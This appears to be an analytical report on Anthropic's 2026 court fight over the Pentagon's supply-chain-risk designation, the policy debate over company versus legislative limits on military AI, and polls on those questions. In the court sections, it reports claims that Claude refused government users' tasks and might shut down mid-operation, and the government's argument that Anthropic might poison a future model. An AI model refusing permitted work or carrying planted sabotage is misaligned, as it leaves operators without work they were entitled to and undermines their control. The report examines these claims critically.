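| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the official must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress wrote § 3252 out of concern that foreign suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

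On 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, the boycott and the § 3252 designation, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. MeriTalk reported that the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. After these early rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but contractors could not use it on Pentagon work.

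### The ruling for Anthropic

Lin decided that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under § 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated openly what it would not allow. She wrote that a supplier does not become an enemy of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

The government also changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael had first stressed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, which the company had no technical means of doing. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could try this, and that the Pentagon tests every model before using it and decides whether to install a new one. The lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, leaving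 only their claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but Lin found no sign that he had considered any, including the obvious one of no longer buying Claude. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott, although he had never withdrawn it.

Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and by not giving it a chance to respond first. On the second point, she relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a technology company, and heard its response before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

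Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The dispute was about the penalties that went beyond that choice.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk the statute covers.

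The majority cited three main facts in support. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, Reuters reported.

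The majority therefore asked whether the military could depend on Claude to do as it was told, whereas Lin asked whether Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. The broader wording of § 4713 makes the majority's question easier to fit into the law, because "any person" includes a friendly American supplier and "manipulate" is milder than "subvert".

The majority's evidence is weaker than it first appears. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved commercial Claude rather than the Pentagon's version. In the overseas operation, Anthropic asked a question but told the Pentagon it had no objection. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that Claude failed or that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop the operation.

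The general worry is still reasonable. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the Pentagon did not choose, and no test can cover every situation in a war. But the same is true of every large language model, including those that replaced Claude. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, a secretary of war could exclude any AI developer they chose.

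On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. "Promptly" is generous, because Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief that it received the notice on 4 March but the determination itself only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment, as the law professor Eugene Volokh noted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in the widely used lawsuit database Clearinghouse, Henderson argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of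 a supply-chain risk. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not", because the view it attributes to her was the majority's.

Michael's attempts to show malice had not persuaded Henderson. "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", she said at the hearing (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Bloomberg Government reported that she also called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

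Her question about malice concerns the main disagreement over the text. Congress placed "or otherwise manipulate" after sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it. On that reading, § 4713 requires a hostile or underhand act, and openly telling a customer what a product is not allowed to do is not one. If "manipulate" instead has its broad dictionary meaning, a supplier that shapes how its product behaves could be covered even without bad intent.

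*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) points out that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. On this point Henderson's reading seems stronger, since almost every software maker limits what its product can do, and Congress is unlikely to have meant all of them. The best reply is that Congress used "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the 2018 one, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further. But "any person" only determines who can pose a risk, not what that person must be likely to do.

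### Speech or a contract term

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions but does not require it to accept a supplier's terms.

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded in 2025 by awarding it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the company refused the clause. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", he wrote. Lin noted that the usage restrictions had been in place for two years and that, according to the record, nobody in government had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

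Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised what the Pentagon wanted to do with AI. The government acted the next day, so the timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked it.

Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence, and it supports Katsas's view. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic unless it accepted the clause, but he did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. The strongest evidence for Lin's view is Michael's assessment, which listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons for calling the company a risk.

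The courts also applied different tests. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. When motives are mixed, the side with the burden of proof is more likely to lose.

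The contract dispute probably explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why defence contractors had to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic. A wish to make an example of Anthropic explains these wider measures, which only Lin had to rule on, much better. The language of both social media posts supports that explanation.

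### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private companies to supply what the country needs for its defence. Hegseth raised it on 24 February as an alternative to the designation. He never used it, so no court has decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

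Lin thought the threat undermined the case for the designation, because using the act would have required the government to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation required treating it as a danger. She cited Michael's friendly email of 4 March as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

A defender of the Pentagon could say that a product can be essential while its maker is unreliable, and that an army relying on such a product would want to take control of the supply. This argument makes sense if the Pentagon fears that Anthropic will withhold or restrict Claude, but not if it fears that Anthropic will secretly corrupt the model, because a company forced to hand over its product has more reason to corrupt it.

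The ultimatum has a similar weakness. Hegseth offered to drop both threats if Anthropic accepted the clause, but a company planning sabotage could have signed anyway. Government lawyers later told Lin that the danger existed whatever the contract said, which makes it hard to see why signing would have satisfied Hegseth. Both threats make the most sense as ways to get Anthropic to accept the clause. This conclusion weakens the Pentagon's case on sabotage but helps its case on speech.

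### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. The company argued that the majority's reading gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

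The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most requests of this kind. But this request is stronger than most because the panel was split, there is a conflicting ruling on a closely related law, and the issue affects every federal contractor.

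Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from industry associations, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One supported the Pentagon. CCIA, a trade group that had joined a brief for Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

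Both rulings remain in effect unless the court changes its decision. Anthropic may sell to civilian agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

In its largest forecast of losses, Anthropic told Lin that if every measure took effect, its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", and it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Reuters later reported that, according to Anthropic, the designation had already cost it billions.

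Anthropic probably lost less than forecast, at least before the September ruling. The boycott and the government-wide ban threatened the most business, and Lin's order of 26 March suspended both after four weeks. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and that cap did not commit the Pentagon to spending the full amount.

The evidence for smaller losses is firmer. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers and some investors asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. Some of these customers may have bought less or delayed a purchase even if they did not leave, and such losses are very hard to count.

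The September ruling may cost Anthropic more business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion does not require that, but a contractor that uses Claude in one department and bans it in another has to keep the two separate, and may decide that using a different model everywhere is simpler.

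Government lawyers argued that Anthropic had suffered little and cited news reports from April and June 2026 that its revenue was growing. Its valuation had risen too. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended most of the measures.

Even without the suspension, overall growth would be poor evidence of whether the dispute cost the company money, because it doesn't show what the company would have earned otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's revenue rises from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year but would have reached $32 billion without a dispute. The dispute cost it $2 billion even though its revenue tripled. The refusal may also have attracted some customers who admired it, and total revenue can't show that gain either.

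### What the government kept using

The Pentagon kept using Claude for about seven months after declaring it a danger. Hegseth's post of 27 February required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove it "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military stopped using it in about early October.

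A gradual changeover is sensible, because suddenly removing software that units depend on could also endanger them. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the matter was too urgent for Anthropic to respond first. A few weeks' notice would have done the Pentagon little harm if it was going to keep using Claude for months.

Other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced that it would provide Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later Amodei held what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about working together on the model. Lin cited news reports from about the same time that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, whose exclusion of Anthropic under § 4713 was then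 in force.

Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Officials may have judged Mythos too useful to give up, whatever they thought of its maker. If so, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's general business by refusing its terms, but the government still wanted a product for which it had no good substitute.

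## Whether companies or legislatures should set the limits

The two courts decided how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms, but not whether suppliers should set limits on how their products are used. Critics of company limits think only elected governments should decide what armed forces and police may do with a product. Defenders think a seller may refuse business and sometimes should. Others want Congress to settle the question, rather than contract negotiators for the company or the government.

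### The case against company limits

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and that wider access would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon made the same demand of four AI laboratories, even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

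The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the terms of war should come from "those most accountable to the American people", not from "profit-seeking corporations". Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a president who fights a war badly.

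This is a good reason to prefer elected bodies to companies, but it is a stronger argument for Congress than for the Pentagon. Congress never voted on the "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth imposed by memorandum. Voters also can't punish officials for decisions they don't learn about, and much military AI runs on classified networks.

A company's refusal also doesn't prohibit the government from doing anything. The Pentagon may still use another supplier's model, and MeriTalk noted that Judge Lin's ruling left it free to choose one. Thayer's phrase "private veto" is therefore too strong while willing rivals exist, though it would be accurate if every capable supplier refused.

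Thayer also argued that a military can't rely on a supplier that may object, because a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Wei and Shu (2026) developed this concern in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over which AI outputs may inform which actions, how the system assigns tasks to models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who approves the final action. A human operator who approves every strike may still lack this authority if a supplier has already determined which options the operator sees.

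Wei and Shu list five ways a supplier can gain influence without ill intent. The table compares them with what the court found about Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers.

| Route | How the supplier gains influence | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Policy injection | It trains the model to refuse, or puts limits in the contract | Yes, through two contractual bans and perhaps some trained refusals |
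| Version drift | Its updates change what the model will do | Little, because the Pentagon tested each version before installing it |
| Withdrawal | It suspends, narrows or reprices access | Only for future models |
| Audit asymmetry | The customer can't work out why the model refused or changed an answer | Probably, as with any large language model |
| Drift through convenience | Staff adapt their expectations to one model's habits | Possible, since the Pentagon relied on one supplier for this work |

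Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than the general argument implies. It was mostly unable to suddenly update or withdraw its AI, the two actions that would matter most in the middle of an operation.

Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, checks outputs and keeps records, and commercial models would plug into it. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. They report no experiments and keep the design's inner workings secret, so readers can't judge how well it would work. But the general advice is sensible, and it weakens the case for the "any lawful use" clause, because a military that can swap models easily can let each vendor keep its limits and send the tasks one vendor forbids to another.

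Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, arguing that governments should hold the parameters of open-weight models, which no vendor can withdraw. This would remove most of the supplier's leverage, but it would leave the military with somewhat weaker models because the best ones are still closed.

A third complaint is that Anthropic became embedded in military systems and then reserved a say over lawful operations. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may do this. Anthropic's limits were in place from the start, however, and the Pentagon asked to change the terms. The complaint would be fair against a vendor that added restrictions once its customer depended on it.

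### The case for company limits

The simplest argument for letting companies set limits is that a seller may decline business, which Thayer concedes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a constitutional argument in a post about its brief supporting Anthropic (2026). It argued that developers make expressive choices when they build a language model, and that forcing a company to remove safeguards would therefore compel it to express something different. The courts have not settled this question, and EFF (2026) acknowledged in September that Lin had left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are protected speech in themselves.

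A company's right to refuse a sale doesn't show that it chooses its limits well. The right also gets weaker when there are fewer suppliers. When one bakery of many turns down an order, the customer loses little. If a single company had the only model that could find flaws in a country's power grid, its refusal would affect everyone who uses electricity, and most people would want the government to have some say.

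A seller may also know its product's faults better than the buyer does. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led Project Maven, supported Anthropic for this reason. He called its limits "reasonable" and wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. His view carries some weight because he was on the Pentagon's side of the 2018 dispute involving Google. He said he had more sympathy for Anthropic in 2026 than for Google in 2018.

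However, the Pentagon tests models too, and this argument holds only until engineers fix the faults. It also matters little for surveillance, where people worry mostly about models that work well.

The argument that laws are missing applies better to surveillance. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a privacy group, called existing law inadequate in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with a brief in the D.C. Circuit. In the brief, they argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protections for such data narrowly, and that the means of enforcing existing protections are weak. EFF gave the example that an agency could use AI to infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from the websites they visit,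 the accounts they follow and where their phone is during services.

A defender of the Pentagon could answer that legislators sometimes leave a gap in the law deliberately. Congress has known for years that agencies buy personal data, and a company that forbids the practice is imposing a rule that legislators have so far declined to pass. The objection is reasonable, but legislatures fail to act for many reasons besides approval, so inaction is weak evidence of what Congress would decide if it had to vote.

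Company limits are also fragile. Google deleted its pledge on weapons without asking anyone outside the company. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has. But it notes that Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have, played no role because it does not govern military deployments. The paper looks to public institutions instead.

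### The case for legislation

EFF argues that the government must not punish Anthropic, and also that nobody should have to depend on Anthropic. It objects to a few powerful people at the military and an AI company deciding in "closed-door contract negotiations" how much surveillance the public must accept. It believes Congress has "abdicated its responsibility" to protect privacy through legislation. The earlier post called privacy protection by technology companies "something no one wants, including Big Tech".

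Others share this position. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for limits in the annual defence bill. An opinion article in the Irish Times (2026) argues that individual companies should not be the ones to decide how armed forces use AI in war.

Legislation answers the accountability argument better than either alternative. Voters can remove legislators, the text of a statute is public, and a statute binds an agency whichever supplier the agency uses. Legislation would also change what "any lawful use" means in contracts. If Congress prohibited AI systems from choosing and attacking human targets without a person's approval, every contract with that clause would exclude this use without any vendor having to insist on it.

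But Congress might authorise, rather than forbid, the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. A company that objects on grounds of basic rights would then still have to decide whether to sell. A statute would also be hard to enforce on classified networks, where outsiders can't see a breach of the law any more easily than a breach of contract.

The main difficulty is what companies should do before Congress acts. EFF says they must be free to set their own limits until then. It therefore agrees with Anthropic about what should happen now, and with much of AFPI's argument about who should decide in the end.

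### What the public and AI workers think

Both sides appeal to the public's interests, so the public's opinion matters. Four American polls from early 2026 covered the dispute or the issues behind it. Their sponsors were the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026); the polling firm Change Research (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026); the campaign group Demand Progress (*Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War*, 2026); and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

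| Sponsor | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, 25 February | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | Allowed to restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | What should happen if an AI company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military may use it anyway 17% |
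| Demand Progress | Voters; published 11 March | Should the government be able to compel companies to give unrestricted access for military operations? | No 53% |
| ARI | 2,200 adults, 6–8 March | Support for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons | About three quarters in favour |

More Americans sided with the companies than with the military in each poll that offered the choice. The companies' share was lower in the Change Research poll, probably because respondents could also choose a compromise. ARI asked about the limits themselves, not who should set them, so its high figure is as good evidence for legislation as for limits set by companies.

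Naming the people involved seems to have made answers more partisan. In ITIF's poll, 43 percent of Republicans would let companies restrict their technology. When Change Research described the dispute and named Hegseth, 14 percent of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62 percent with Hegseth. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

These opinions may also be shallow, since 56 percent of respondents in ITIF's poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Although a majority would let companies refuse, only 14 percent trusted AI companies most on AI decisions. The same share chose the military, and 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board. Some of the Change Research respondents who rejected all the listed options called for Congress to oversee military AI.

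*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, distinguishes people who oppose machines making life-and-death decisions on principle from those who oppose it only because of the likely results. ITIF's polling found both views: 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 75 percent said AI was not yet reliable enough for such decisions without oversight. Better models should persuade some people who worry about results but few who object on principle.

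*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on certain military applications in the country where they themselves worked. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20 percent work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 percent work on military logistics. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract, and 9 percent opposed it.

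Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) found more favourable views in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a survey of AI professionals at American companies. They asked respondents how they felt in general about working on AI projects that the Pentagon funds through grants or contracts. Thirty-eight percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. A later comparison by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the survey, found that most technology professionals in a second survey were also willing to work on Pentagon projects.

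These results conflict less than they seem to. A Pentagon grant might pay for disaster relief or basic research, and Aiken and colleagues found that respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. The surveys also covered different groups, one published researchers, many of them academics, and the other company staff. Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people and got 160 responses, a four percent response rate. They warned that people who responded might feel differently about the Pentagon from those who did not.

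In the 2019 survey, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer Google employees are known to have resigned over the 2026 Pentagon agreement. This is not a fair test of the survey answers, because Google had agreed to supply a general model, not to build a weapon, but it is still a reason to doubt that researchers who say they would resign would do so.

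No comparable survey covers AI workers during the Anthropic dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that two coalitions, including employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Their letters show organised opposition but not what share of the workforce agreed. None of these polls or surveys included a question about refusing police customers, and people who distrust autonomous weapons may be comfortable with detectives using face recognition.

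### Whether pauses gave legislators time

Amazon hoped Congress would write rules during the company's one-year pause, and Microsoft promised to wait for a national law. This approach works only if a pause limits use of the technology, or at least draws attention to it, and legislators then act.

Members of Congress had introduced bills on face recognition before any of the three companies announced limits. A November 2019 bill would have required federal agents to get a court order for prolonged tracking. Another, in February 2020, would have halted most federal use until a commission recommended rules. On 8 June 2020, the day of IBM's letter, Democrats introduced the Justice in Policing Act, which would have restricted the use of face recognition with federal officers' body cameras. Krishna addressed the letter to five of the bill's leading supporters. The House passed the bill that month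 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never passed it.

Two weeks after Amazon's announcement, Senator Ed Markey and colleagues introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have barred federal agencies from using the technology until Congress explicitly authorised it, and withheld some grants from states and cities without similar bans. They reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a milder bill in 2022 that would have let police use facial recognition to search for a suspect if they had a warrant. None of these bills became law, and Microsoft's condition remains unmet after six and a half years.

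States and cities did more to limit police use of face recognition. San Francisco banned it in May 2019, and Boston, New Orleans, and Portland, Oregon, passed bans between June and December 2020. Vermont adopted a statewide moratorium that October, and Virginia and Maine passed strict laws in 2021.

Several of these limits did not last. Virginia had barred local police from using face recognition without specific permission from the legislature, but in 2022 it replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses and an accuracy requirement. That same year, New Orleans again let its police use face recognition to investigate violent crimes. Vermont added an exception for investigating the sexual exploitation of children, and California's three-year ban on face recognition with police body cameras expired in January 2023. Legislatures, like companies, can reverse their limits, but they have to do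 it by a public vote.

The European Union went furthest. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. Police may still search recorded footage under looser rules. The act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, as Clearview does. It does not apply to military or national security uses.

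In 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the steps in Congress but found that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

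By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A separate bipartisan Senate bill would set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

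| Measure | Outcome | Connection with a company's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on face recognition with body cameras, signed October 2019 | Expired January 2023 | Legislators were already considering it when Axon paused |
| Washington State's rules on government face recognition, signed March 2020 | In force since July 2021 | Microsoft backed the law before announcing its own pause |
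| Justice in Policing Act, June 2020 | Passed the House twice | IBM wrote to its supporters the day they introduced it |
| Federal moratorium bill, June 2020 | Never became law | No evident link |
| Virginia's ban for local police, 2021 | Replaced in 2022 | No evident link |
| EU AI Act, proposed April 2021 | Ban on live police use since February 2025, with exceptions | The European Commission had raised the issue before the pauses |
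| AI provisions in the Senate defence bill, mid-2026 | Approved in committee | Followed Anthropic's refusal by about four months |

The links that can be documented mostly run from legislation to company pauses, which counts against Amazon's argument. IBM was responding to a bill, and Axon paused while California was already debating a ban. The surge in local laws in 2020 came during the pauses, but it also followed a year of earlier bans and coincided with huge protests against police violence, which probably influenced both companies and legislators.

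The pauses could not have given legislators much extra time, because most police forces used other suppliers and could keep searching. Anthropic's refusal also did not stop the military from using language models while Congress deliberated, since the Pentagon kept using Claude until it had replacements.

A refusal can publicize an issue for legislators. The 2026 provisions are the most plausible example, because they deal with a use that Anthropic had just refused to allow and that newspapers had covered for months. But military use of AI was growing quickly, so Congress might have acted without the dispute. Statements from the sponsors about why they acted, or drafts from before February 2026, would be much better evidence than the timing.

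### Self-restraint as a way to forestall law

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies may voluntarily restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worthwhile.

Their model, set out in full in a 1998 working paper, concerns pollution and has three stages. Companies first choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to bear the cost of informing and organising themselves. If they do, both sides lobby over how much more the law should require. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever limits result.

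The total restraint is Z = Z<sub>V</sub> + Z<sub>M</sub>, where Z<sub>V</sub> is voluntary and Z<sub>M</sub> is what the law adds. Consumers stay out of politics if Z<sub>V</sub> alone leaves them at least as well off as the larger total would, after subtracting what they would spend to get it. Because of these political costs, consumers will accept a voluntary limit weaker than the law they could win, and companies can exploit the difference.

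Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a statute on face recognition would be worth 100 to the people who want one, and campaigning for it would cost them 30. They would gain 70 overall, so a voluntary limit worth slightly more than 70 would persuade them to stay at home. If campaigning cost 60, a limit worth slightly more than 40 would be enough. If it cost more than 100, they would never campaign and the companies would not need to do anything. If it cost only 5, the companies would have to offer nearly as much as the law would impose, and might prefer to take their chances in the legislature. (The full model is more complicated, because voluntary limits also change how hard each side lobbies and what law would result.)

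Under the model's conditions, when companies forestall regulation by restraining themselves, both sides are better off because neither has to pay for a political fight. The model also implies that making campaigning too cheap could backfire, since companies might then stop restraining themselves.

That favourable result depends on assumptions that poorly fit pauses on AI sales. In the model, voluntary restraint is binding, like cleaner equipment built into a factory. Amazon can end its moratorium at any time, so campaigners who stopped campaigning in return for it would have no guarantee that it would last. Consumers in the model are also identical, whereas the risk of a wrongful arrest falls on relatively few people, who may get little from a compromise that satisfies everyone else.

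The companies in the model are also alike, but each would rather let the others bear the cost of restraint. Maxwell and colleagues show that companies can still forestall a law without coordinating, though in fewer circumstances. In face recognition, Clearview and other suppliers never joined the pause. Police still had plenty of suppliers, so the pause should not have satisfied anyone who wanted them to stop using the technology.

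The paper's evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40 percent, although no regulation required the reduction. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members per resident had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped.

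Heavy pollution might affect where environmentalists live or whether they join a group. To allow for this, the study predicted membership from factors such as education and voting, and used the predicted figure instead of the actual one. This helps only if those factors don't affect pollution in other ways, and education might, for instance by attracting cleaner businesses. The result is therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, and weaker evidence that their restraint prevents one.

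A 1986 law required factories to publish how much pollution they released, so the public could check whether they had cut it. No similar law makes AI companies disclose which police forces and armies they supply.

### Telling the two explanations apart

A company that wants time for legislation and one that wants to avoid legislation may issue identical announcements. Their later behaviour should differ.

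| Evidence | If the company wants to forestall a law | If it wants time for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | It opposes strong bills or promotes weak ones | It backs a specific, enforceable bill |
| When the threat of a law fades | It relaxes the limit | It keeps the limit and keeps asking for a law |
| Across states and countries | It restrains itself most where a law is likeliest | It applies the same limit wherever law is missing |
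| Internal documents | They discuss avoiding regulation | They discuss what the law should require |

Amazon's record doesn't fit simple forestalling very well, because the company kept its moratorium long after the federal bills had stalled. But keeping it may cost Amazon little, since it had few known police customers, while ending it would bring bad publicity. Campaigners also kept demanding statutes despite the pauses, which suggests that forestalling didn't work as the model describes, though a company could still have attempted it.

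Axon's case is also mixed evidence for the theory. The company paused while California was considering a ban, as the theory predicts, but the state passed the ban anyway. Axon waited almost three years after the ban expired before starting its trial in Canada.

Microsoft supported Washington State's law, which allowed government agencies to use face recognition under certain conditions, while the ACLU's Washington branch opposed it as too weak. Microsoft's support suggests that a company may also welcome regulation as a chance to help write rules that its own products already meet. A company's call for a law therefore does not show that it wants a strict one.

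Lobbying records are of limited help because American companies have to disclose only which bills and issues they lobbied on, not which side they took. Internal emails or testimony from the officials they met would be far more informative. Without them, the most useful public evidence is whether a company supports a bill that would bind it after its own pause ends.

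## How AI developers restrict dangerous models to chosen customers

Anthropic sells direct access to Mythos, its strongest line of models for finding flaws in software, only to organisations it has approved. Amazon, by contrast, sells face comparison to everyone except police departments investigating crimes.

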